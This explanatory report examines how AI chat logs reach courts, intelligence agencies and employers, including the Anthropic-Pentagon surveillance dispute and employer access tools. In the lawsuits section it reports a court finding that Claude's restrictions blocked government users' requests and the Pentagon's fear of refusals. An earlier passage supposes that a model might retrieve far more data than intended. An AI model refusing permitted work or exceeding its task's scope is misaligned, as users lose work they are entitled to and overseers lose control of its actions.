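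Legal privilege exempts some records from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication with a lawyer for legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In early 2026, two federal courts reached different conclusions about whether these rules cover conversations with an AI.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a man accused of wire fraud had used Claude to prepare for talks with his lawyers. The judge ruled that prosecutors could use the transcripts because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant had used it on his own initiative. Mondaq reports that the judge also relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows disclosure to third parties, including the government. Federal agents had obtained the transcripts from devices they seized, not from Anthropic, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks*.

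In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself in an employment discrimination suit used ChatGPT to draft her court papers. A magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that her prompts were protected work product. According to RoboRhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence*, he treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person to whom she had revealed her thinking.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who had not asked him to use Claude. But the judges disagreed about whether typing something into a chatbot amounts to telling a third party. That disagreement matters beyond privilege, because if a privacy policy that mentions disclosure to the government makes a conversation non-confidential, prosecutors can argue that it also defeats any expectation of privacy under the Fourth Amendment. Kagan's opinion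 in *Chatrie* weighs against that argument. In the Kim case, prosecutors argued that chatbots offer no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The judge allowed the warrant without deciding the privilege question, leaving Kim free to claim privilege later for particular items.

Even the more generous ruling covers only preparation for a lawsuit, so it would not protect Samira's questions about prayer times or the march. Some people have proposed a new privilege for conversations with AI, but US courts do not currently recognise one.

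## Bulk analysis by security agencies and authoritarian states

When police seek a warrant for a conversation log, a judge can refuse it and the provider can object. Security agencies can often get records on far more people without seeking court approval for each person. They can buy the data, collect it under foreign-intelligence law, make domestic companies hand it over, or take it from a poorly secured database. Conversation logs have already ended up with a data broker and on the open internet, but no security agency is publicly known to have obtained them in bulk.

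### Buying data

Commercially available information is personal data that a government can buy without a warrant, usually from data brokers, which are companies that collect and resell such data. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists several reported purchases by the US military. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing histories. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* reports that Senator Ron Wyden has named the tax authority, the FBI and the border agency as buyers of location or browsing data.

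Samira asks her assistant when to pray. If she had used that app for prayer times instead, data on her movements might have been for sale, and a buyer could have guessed her religion without a language model.

The government argues that *Carpenter* limits what it can compel a company to hand over, and that buying data involves no compulsion. A 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, found that those agencies treated purchased data as "publicly available information". It also warned that such data could reveal intimate details and help someone pry into private lives.

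The internal rules are loose. A 2024 policy framework calls for extra protection for sensitive purchases, but each agency decides whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal data. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced the Biden-era rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but does not specify how to ensure it. Bills to ban such purchases have not become law.

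Just Security lists no purchases of chatbot logs. The traffic database reportedly includes the contents of some communications, but it would not normally hold readable prompts, because browsers encrypt what they send to an AI provider. Software on the user's device can still read the conversations. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that browser extensions with about eight million users were copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants, and that their operator shared the data with an affiliated data broker. An agency could buy chats from such a broker, though nobody has shown that one has.

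Language models also make purchased data more useful. Older tools, such as those of the software company Palantir, linked datasets through shared identifiers like a phone number. A language model can connect records by their content, and it lets an analyst search by characteristic instead of by name, for example by asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest. A small team with a language model could now compile more files than the US Army did during the Vietnam War, when it used some 1,500 agents to monitor anti-war and civil-rights groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

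Many of the warnings produced by bulk analysis would be wrong. Just Security cites a study that found five language models were all overconfident in their answers. It also points out that an analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one. An analyst in that position has a low threshold for suspicion, regardless of the legal standard.

### Foreign-intelligence collection and Section 702

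Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the scope of the programme once a year but does not approve individual targets. The agencies pick targets by phone number or email address. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

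Although that number is large, Section 702 doesn't let an agency search everyone. The agency has to select a person before it can demand their messages, so it can't ask a provider for every foreigner who mentioned a march.

The collection includes Americans' messages to and from targets. The FBI can search the stored data for a particular American without a warrant. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The debate in Congress is mainly about whether to require a warrant for these searches.

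The law was due to expire in April 2026. Congress first extended it by only ten days because members of both parties were holding out for a warrant requirement, as Guariglia (2026) reported in *Keep Pushing*. It lapsed on 12 June, after President Trump lost Democratic support for renewal by choosing Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence office temporarily.

Collection continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law allows collection until the certification expires. Companies still have to hand over data, as McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that the certification lasts until 17 March 2027. In November, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats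 on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took office. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

It is not publicly known whether agencies have obtained any conversation logs under Section 702, and the ranges in AI companies' transparency reports are too wide to show whether they have. But a provider that stores a foreign user's chats in readable form holds much the same kind of record as an email or cloud company, and an agency could probably demand it. The proposed warrant rule would protect only Americans, so it would not help Samira if she lived outside the United States, used an American assistant and became a target.

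### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US military and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, fought publicly over the military's wish to use AI on bulk data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* describes the background. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version for national-security work. Anthropic's terms for that version prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

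That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to all but the two prohibited uses. It told the court that Claude was not safe enough for either. In a surveillance task, for example, the model might retrieve much more information than intended and so break privacy law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The Pentagon held that no company should dictate how it makes operational decisions.

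On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to drop its exceptions. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and that if such surveillance was legal, this was "only because the law has not yet caught up".

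On the morning of the last day of negotiations, the Pentagon offered to remove qualifying phrases such as "as appropriate" from its promises, according to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*. That afternoon, Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data collected from Americans. The magazine wrote that this data "could include" people's questions to chatbots, search histories, GPS movements and credit-card transactions. Anthropic's leaders refused, and the deal collapsed.

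The New York Times, citing people briefed on the talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans, such as location and web browsing. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on commercial data.

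The Atlantic relied on an unnamed source familiar with the negotiations, and its wording leaves unclear whether the Pentagon had asked about chatbot questions or the magazine was giving an example of what bulk data can contain. The dispute was about using Claude to analyse data obtained elsewhere. Neither account describes a request for the conversations of Claude's own users or indicates that the Pentagon already had chat logs for Claude to analyse.

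### The Pentagon's answer and OpenAI's contract

The Pentagon replied that it did not need the clause. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Michael said the department always complied with the law and with constitutional protections for civil liberties.

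OpenAI announced its own deal as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept control of its own safety systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*, its contract restricted the "unconstrained" collection of Americans' private information but did not explicitly forbid collecting publicly available information. Since the government classes purchased data as public, the clause did not cover that data, which Anthropic had wanted to exclude.

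An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the military could use public information only for authorised national-security missions, under strict oversight. When asked, Altman said he worried about a later dispute over what was legal. Within days he announced additional wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. That covers much of what Anthropic had asked for. The word "intentionally" weakens the ban, because an agency could say it was looking for foreign agents and came across Americans on the way.

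In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. A few months earlier, an official had admitted to Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. Patel predicted that a provider's refusal would delay a government only briefly, and that looks right so far, at least where several suppliers are willing.

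### What counts as mass domestic surveillance

Both sides said they opposed mass domestic surveillance. They could both say this because they defined the phrase differently, and the meaning of each word in it is open to dispute.

The first disagreement is about whether it matters how an agency gets the data. The government holds that buying records on the open market is not surveillance, even if the records cover millions of people. Just Security judges the practice by its outcome, which is that the government holds and analyses vast amounts of information about Americans.

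Another question is which data counts as "domestic". The government excludes foreign-intelligence programmes, even though they also collect Americans' messages. Anthropic seems to have accepted this part of the government's definition, since it was prepared to let Claude work on such material. Its restriction therefore covered less than many civil-liberties groups would want.

One hard question is whether surveillance happens when an agency collects data or when somebody reads it. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the government argued that records of who called whom deserved less privacy protection than what people said. Analysts could look at only a small part of that collection. Suppose an agency buys location data on a million people in a city, has a model assess all of them, and shows an officer only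 the 500 most likely to attend Saturday's march, so that no human looks at data on the other 999,500. Peter Asaro, an expert on autonomous weapons quoted by Scientific American, would still call this mass surveillance, because he considers any mass data collection that someone asks an AI to examine to be surveillance of that kind.

Asaro's definition seems closer to what people fear. Someone whose record a model read but did not select has lost less than someone on the list, but has still undergone a political test without knowing it. However, the definition would also cover a model scanning shipping records for sanctions violations, which few people would object to. A workable rule probably has to depend on the purpose of the search and what can happen to the people it finds, as well as the number of records.

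Mass domestic surveillance is already unlawful under the narrow definition, as the Pentagon said, but much of it is legal under the broad one, as Amodei said. The Pentagon's refusal to rule out using commercial data suggests that it wanted to keep the option. But it may also have refused on principle, since it objected to any supplier setting limits on its operations.

Outside experts were divided too. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security said it was reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but that the lack of clear rules created distrust. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the department already had adequate policies and the dispute was mostly about "personalities and politics". Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wanted neither the Pentagon nor a company to write the rules.

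### The lawsuits

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and the results conflict.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
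| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| What Anthropic challenged | One of the two designations, and the bans announced by Trump and Hegseth | The other designation, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process | The Pentagon had good grounds to see a security risk in Claude |
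| Next step | The judge blocked the measures permanently | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

The California judge, Rita Lin, wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Daily Journal, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*). In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had already blocked government users' requests more than once. It also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's views on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply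 chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed similar rulings before.

Neither court decided whether the government may have an AI model analyse purchased data on Americans. Lin had said in March that the policy question was not hers to answer. According to EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), her August ruling also did not decide whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. So a provider can criticise the government, but it has no clear right to keep its government business if it insists on a surveillance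 clause. EFF argues more broadly that Americans' privacy should not depend on closed-door contract negotiations and that Congress should set the limits.

### States that control their providers

A government with enough power over the companies in its territory can force them to cooperate, so it needs neither a data broker nor a willing contractor. During the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to take control of how the model was used, not of its users' logs, and he did not carry out the threat. Anthropic could also refuse in public and sue.

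Chinese law gives companies much less choice about cooperating with the authorities. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to keep records and report to the authorities when they discover a user doing something illegal, which can include criticising the government. American companies can choose whether to refer most threats to the police.

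The same 2023 rules also forbid providers from unlawfully passing users' inputs to others. That may protect users from a rival company or a dishonest employee, but it offers little protection from a security service with legal authority to request the data. Foreign users are exposed as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in early 2025, stated in its privacy policy that it stored the data it collected on servers in China.

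Since 2018, Russia has required many online services to store the contents of users' messages for up to six months and to give them to the security services on request. Since September 2025, people in Russia can also be fined for deliberately searching the internet for material on the state's list of extremist works. A Russian court may have to decide whether a question to an AI assistant counts as a search, but it is easy to argue that it does if the assistant looks things up online.

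These laws establish what the two governments can demand, but they are not evidence that police have searched chatbot logs for critics. Such a search is plausible in China, because police in Xinjiang already treat the use of certain apps as grounds for suspicion.

### The Chinese official who used ChatGPT

The best evidence of how much a conversation log can reveal about political repression comes from a user involved in carrying it out. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that an official linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT rather like a work diary to record a campaign against dissidents. The official described operators posing as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident living in the United States. OpenAI's investigators found activity elsewhere on the internet that matched descriptions in the log.

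ChatGPT is not officially available in China, and the official was describing secret work to a company in a rival country. If someone whose job involves surveillance can be that careless, ordinary users are unlikely to be more careful.

The case also shows what a provider can do with its logs. OpenAI noticed the account, read the conversations, worked out what sort of organisation the user belonged to and checked the story against outside sources. It used this ability to expose people who were persecuting dissidents. A company controlled by the official's own government could investigate a dissident who used a chatbot to plan a protest or draft a leaflet in the same way. The report does not show that OpenAI examines everyone this closely, since its investigators concentrate on accounts they suspect of abuse. But policy and staff time are what limit these investigations, and language models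 reduce the staff time needed.

### Stolen and leaked conversations

A state can also obtain user data without the provider's cooperation. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open online without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories in plain text. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz alerted the company, but it isn't known whether anyone else had already copied the data.

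Users can also expose conversations by accident. In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results after users shared them through a link and ticked a box that made them discoverable. Many of these users probably did not understand what the box did. OpenAI removed the option.

Both leaks and browser extensions have therefore exposed large numbers of conversation logs. An intelligence agency that found an open database could read it without a court order, and the users and the provider might never know. Leaked logs are usually less complete than the provider's own, and some lack names. An agency would have to re-identify the writers of those logs, which is easier for a government that already holds detailed records on its population.

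### People punished for what they typed

Police have acted on prompts, but mostly in cases about violence, such as the arrests in Florida and Strasbourg. Neither case was about political opinions, although the Strasbourg case shows that police can send an armed unit to someone's home because of a question alone.

China's first widely reported arrest over the use of ChatGPT came in 2023, when police in Gansu province detained a man who had used it to write false stories about a fatal train crash. The police pursued him because he had published the stories on social media, and they did not need his conversation log to find him. He would probably have faced the same charge if he had written them himself.

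In a case against a dissenter based only on private prompts, police would use the log both to find the person and as evidence of the offence. No such case is well documented, but this is weak reassurance because a secret police force has little reason to disclose how it chose whom to question.

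## What employers can see and infer

An employer that provides a company AI account is the provider's customer, and on many business plans it can get the conversation log directly. It therefore rarely needs a warrant or a data broker to read what its staff type into the account.

### Company accounts

OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* tells staff that their administrator may be able to read, export, keep or delete their prompts, files and replies, depending on the plan. With ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, an employer can copy conversations into other software for legal searches, leak prevention or security. These copies include chats locked with a PIN. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only a workspace owner can grant access to messages, so an ordinary administrator can't browse them. OpenAI holds these logs for 30 days, but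 the employer can keep downloading them and decide how long to store its copies. When OpenAI launched the tools, it listed memories among the available records, so an employer may get ChatGPT's profile of a user as well as the conversations.

| Product | What the employer can get | Who can get it | Private or deleted chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Chats, files and memories | People to whom a workspace owner grants access | PIN-locked chats are in the logs |
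| Claude Enterprise | Chats, files and projects, plus agent sessions in beta | The Primary Owner, and Owners with a key | Incognito chats are in the exports |
| Gemini app with Google Vault | Prompts and replies | Vault administrators | Deleted chats remain if a retention rule covers them |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompts and replies | Reviewers whom the employer appoints | The longest retention policy applies |

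Employers can read chats that a private mode keeps out of the user's own history. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* explains that Anthropic keeps incognito chats on its Team and Enterprise plans for at least 30 days and includes them in the employer's exports. Google let administrators search Gemini prompts by user and date (Google, 2025), then added retention rules that override the user's settings (Google, 2026). Administrators can still read a chat covered by such a rule after the employee deletes it.

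Smaller companies may see much less. On ChatGPT Business, members don't automatically see each other's chats and nobody can export the workspace's data, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. OpenAI's notice to staff also covers this plan, so employees can't tell from it alone how much their employer can read.

OpenAI's enterprise privacy page used to state that within an organisation "only end users can view their conversations". ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that OpenAI replaced this in May 2026 with a sentence allowing administrators to view, export and delete users' conversations. The compliance tools existed by then, so the new wording probably described a power employers already had.

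According to OpenAI's help pages, employees who leave immediately lose access to their Enterprise chats, which are kept or deleted under the employer's retention policy. In a dispute over a dismissal, the employer may therefore be the only side with the full log, unless a court orders the employer to share it.

### Personal accounts on work devices

A personal account normally stays outside the employer's control, even if the user switches between it and a work account in the same app. But if someone signed up with a work email address and the employer later claims that email domain, OpenAI may turn the account into a managed one, and the administrator may gain access to its data.

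The employer can also record the conversation on the device, without involving the provider. Microsoft sells a tool that captures prompts typed into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. It usually requires Microsoft's Edge browser, an employer-managed computer and a policy that turns on content capture. In its deployment guide, Microsoft rates the impact on users as "Medium" and notes that capture may affect their expectations of privacy. In *Monitor Employee Activity on ChatGPT To Prevent Data Loss*, the monitoring company Teramind advertises screen recordings of full ChatGPT sessions.

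When someone uses a work VPN, their employer can see that they visited ChatGPT, but encryption normally hides the prompt unless the employer has also put software or a security certificate on the laptop. Just Security advises staff to avoid private tasks on a work VPN, even on their own laptop, but its claim that the employer can see everything they do there is too strong for chatbots.

US employers can generally read what passes through their own systems. Some states, including New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine, require them to tell staff about monitoring, according to *Your boss’s monitoring app didn’t just watch you* (Bussewitz, Associated Press, 2026). Courts have occasionally protected personal accounts. *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026) describes *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency*, in which New Jersey's highest court held that an employee could expect her emails to her lawyer to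 stay private even though she had opened them on a company laptop. The company's policy was ambiguous and the emails were legally privileged, so the ruling may not help Samira if she uses a laboratory computer to ask her own ChatGPT account about sick leave.

Many people don't keep their work and personal AI accounts separate. The security company Harmonic analysed 1.9 million minutes of AI use and found that 45.6% of personal activity took place on employer-paid plans (Salivio, 2026, *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study*). Harmonic sells products that address this problem, so its figures may not be typical. But if they are roughly right, employers hold many private conversations they didn't ask for.

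### Software that scores what staff write

For decades, employers have been able to search email for keywords. Language models can also estimate how people feel. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, a workplace psychologist at the survey company Qualtrics, says the models can identify how strongly staff feel about an issue and what they intend to do. He distinguishes "listening", which an employer announces and reports only in aggregate, from "monitoring", which is often secret and leads to punishment.

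An employer that collects messages to measure a department's mood can use the same software and messages to look up one unhappy person, so the distinction between the two uses is one of policy. The results may also be hard to interpret. Green (2026) reports in *Employee listening* that such software can detect a falling mood in a team but not its cause.

Monitoring software can also pass data to outsiders. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) tested nine widely used monitoring products and found that all nine sent identifying information about workers to third parties. Bussewitz reports that the products sent names and emails to recipients including Facebook and Google, and data on online activity to 145 outside domains, one of them belonging to the Russian search company Yandex. The study did not find that the products sent out AI conversations.

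### Finding organisers and internal critics

No public case shows an employer using an AI chat log to find union organisers. In September, Illingworth (2026) wrote in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that no employer had been shown to discipline someone over what they typed into a company AI tool. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, because most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

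Employers have already used other kinds of data to predict unionising and investigate staff. In 2020, Business Insider reported that the grocery chain Whole Foods was scoring its stores, not individual workers, on their risk of unionising, using measures such as racial diversity and the distance to the nearest union office. At a BT call centre in Dundee, a single report of misuse led managers to go through three months of Teams messages and dismiss two people for gross misconduct. The messages were about a colleague, not a union. Illingworth reports that both employees won unfair dismissal claims and that the judge found the managers had "a completely closed mind".

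An employer could easily extend this monitoring to union organisers. Microsoft's compliance software can flag any prompt that matches chosen keywords or a trained classifier, and it can send every AI conversation to reviewers. Microsoft offers it to catch harassment and leaks, but an employer could enter "union vote" as a keyword. This would be repurposing, which means using records for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Such monitoring would flag an organiser who asked how to call a vote, but also a payroll clerk who asked how to deduct union dues.

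In the United States, such a search would probably be illegal. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. The board that enforces it has long treated spying on organising, or giving the impression of spying, as a violation. The law is less clear about an employer that logs everything for security and happens to come across an organiser. In 2022 the board's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, proposed presuming that intrusive monitoring is unlawful if it would tend to deter organising, but her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. It is also unsettled whether a private question to a chatbot counts as acting together, though it may if the person is preparing for group action.

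Proving that monitoring led to a dismissal is also difficult. Bussewitz interviewed Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whose employer timed her calls and appointments. Duong went on medical leave, began volunteering with pharmacists who were organising a union, and says her employer dismissed her after the leave. An outsider can't tell whether the employer acted on her organising, her health or her appointment times.

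Critics have less protection than organisers. The First Amendment does not restrict private employers, although some states, including California, protect employees' political activity. Government employees have more protection. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a police detective's superiors demoted him because they thought he was supporting a mayoral candidate, when he had only collected a campaign sign for his mother. The Supreme Court held that he could sue despite their mistake. The same reasoning would help a government employee whom a model wrongly labelled as a dissenter.

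### Pregnancy, disability, age and plans to leave

An employer already knows its employees' ages, but employees often choose when, or whether, to disclose a pregnancy or disability. An employee who asks the company's AI assistant how late in pregnancy she can fly has given her employer a strong hint that she is pregnant, and the employer needs no sophisticated analysis to notice it.

The best-documented dispute is about scoring staff on their recorded activity, which doesn't depend on inferring hidden traits. In May 2026, Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of them sued. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, they claim that internal AI tools had scored staff on keystrokes, emails, documents, browser history and how much they used AI. All 26 had taken protected leave, and according to Fortune (2026) they argue that many of the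 scores could not increase during it.

Suppose one employee earns 10 points in each month she works and takes four months of maternity leave, so she ends the year with 80. A colleague who earns 8 points every month ends with 96, so a ranking by total points puts the less productive person ahead. Dividing by months worked would correct this. Neither the ranking nor the correction requires data about pregnancy.

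Meta denies the allegations. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, the company says human managers used neutral criteria to choose whom to lay off. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs but found that the case raised "serious questions". Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* notes that he left open a later injunction for plaintiffs whose visas Meta sponsors. Someone in Samira's position could lose her right to stay in the country as well as her job.

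US law prohibits employers from treating a worker worse because they believe she is pregnant or disabled, even if a model inferred this and she never told anyone. The Americans with Disabilities Act also protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled, unless the supposed condition is both minor and short-lived. US law also prohibits disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without a good business reason. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but workers can still bring them. Since January 2026, Illinois has explicitly banned employers from using AI with discriminatory effects, whether or not they intended them.

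Showing what the employer believed is usually the hard part. Detailed logging may help the worker here, since OpenAI records every authenticated request to its compliance system. If a manager retrieved Samira's chats the week before ending her contract, her lawyer could ask for evidence of the retrieval.

Employers openly try to predict who will leave, and Granger recommends combining behavioural data, surveys and written comments to do so. In 2019, IBM's chief executive said its software could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were about to quit. That figure means little without a base rate. If 5% of staff quit in a given period, a program that predicts everyone will stay is also 95% accurate. Planning to leave is not a protected trait in US law, so an employer can usually deny someone a promotion because of such a prediction. Doing so is legally riskier if the software treats time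 off as a sign of leaving, because it may then flag people who have been ill or had a child.

### Naming the author of an anonymous complaint

Employers have for years gone to court to identify anonymous reviewers. In 2022, a federal court in California ordered the review site Glassdoor to identify people who had criticised the toy company Zuru. There is no documented case of an employer using a language model to identify reviewers, although the authorship tests described earlier make it plausible.

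An employer has two advantages over a stranger. It holds samples of everyone's writing, so it can compare the complaint with the emails of people who have never published a word, and it has a short list of suspects. Suppose that *n* people are equally likely to have written the complaint, and that its style is *L* times as likely if a particular person wrote it as if someone else did. The chance that this person is the author is then

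L / (L + n − 1).

With L = 30, the chance that the matched employee wrote the complaint is 61% in a team of 20 and 1.5% in a company of 2,000. A manager who knows that the complaint came from one team could easily treat the match as proof, despite a 39% chance of accusing the wrong colleague. The chance of a mistake is higher if the author has left the company and isn't among the suspects.

An employer may not need stylometry to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint. If an employee asks the company's assistant to polish the complaint, the employer can search the conversation logs for its wording. Using the assistant to disguise the writing style would then identify the employee more reliably than leaving the text alone.

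US labour law may protect a complaint about working conditions that someone makes with or on behalf of colleagues, and various whistleblower laws forbid retaliation for reporting certain offences. EU law goes further for formal reports of wrongdoing, because a 2019 directive requires employers with 50 or more workers to set up reporting channels that keep the reporter's identity confidential. An angry online review would not usually qualify for this protection.

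### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and exclude the analysis of written text. An employer can't use AI to judge a call-centre worker's mood from her tone of voice, but the ban doesn't stop it from using AI to judge her mood from her chat messages. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) lists the tone and pitch of conversations with customers among the things that employers can now monitor. The Act's ban on using AI to deduce union membership or political opinions also covers only inferences from biometric data.

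Text analysis may still fall into the Act's high-risk category, which includes systems for choosing whom to hire, promote or dismiss and for evaluating staff. Employers that use a high-risk system will have to tell workers and their representatives beforehand and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

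The GDPR applies. Its special categories of personal data include trade-union membership, and an employee's consent is seldom valid because refusing an employer is difficult. Countries can add stricter employment rules. In Germany, for instance, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff.

The strictest rules cover delivery riders, drivers and others who work through online platforms. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, bars platforms from processing workers' private conversations, predicting whether they will organise, or inferring their health, religion, political opinions or migration status. Unlike the AI Act's bans, these rules don't depend on biometric data. They would stop an employer from drawing most of the conclusions that Samira's four questions suggest, but they don't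 cover laboratory technicians.

### The employer's reasons for reading

Employers have good reasons to keep some of these records. Staff paste customer data and trade secrets into chatbots. Financial regulators require many firms to keep business communications, and a court may order any company to preserve evidence. An employer that ignores a harassment complaint can be liable for what follows. Employers can also fairly argue that they pay for the account and that staff can use their own accounts for private matters.

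These reasons justify keeping a log more often than reading it. A duty to preserve evidence doesn't require a manager to look at the log before there is a dispute. Microsoft's software can block someone from pasting credit-card numbers into ChatGPT, which protects the data better than discovering a leak afterwards and doesn't require anyone to read the rest of the chat. A harassment complaint does justify reading messages, but only those of the people involved, from around the time in question.

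The European Court of Human Rights set a similar limit in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had read an engineer's private messages, including some about his health and sex life, on an account he had opened for work. The court held that Romania's courts had failed to protect him because they had not properly checked whether he knew how far the monitoring went, why the company needed to read the messages and whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

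Microsoft's software hides users' names from reviewers by default and limits who can investigate. This guards against casual snooping, but reviewers see the full text of a flagged message, and Samira's visa question would identify her to anyone who knows the team. Employers also have a selfish reason not to look. If a manager reads about an employee's illness and later dismisses her, the manager will have to persuade a court that the illness made no difference.

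### How common monitoring is, and how workers respond

Estimates of how many workers are electronically monitored vary widely. LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You* puts the figure at more than two thirds of US workers. A survey described in ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control* found lower rates, with one in three technology workers and 17% of education workers monitored. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted as monitoring, and workers can't report monitoring they don't know about. These figures cover things like location, activity and pace of work, so they give little idea of how often employers read AI conversations.

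Employers monitor some workers more than others. In a statewide survey by the California Labor Lab, about 20% of Black workers and 19% of Hispanic workers strongly agreed that their employer monitored their work speed, compared with 12% of Asian and Pacific Islander workers. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that employers often try the most intrusive tools first on the workers with the least power.

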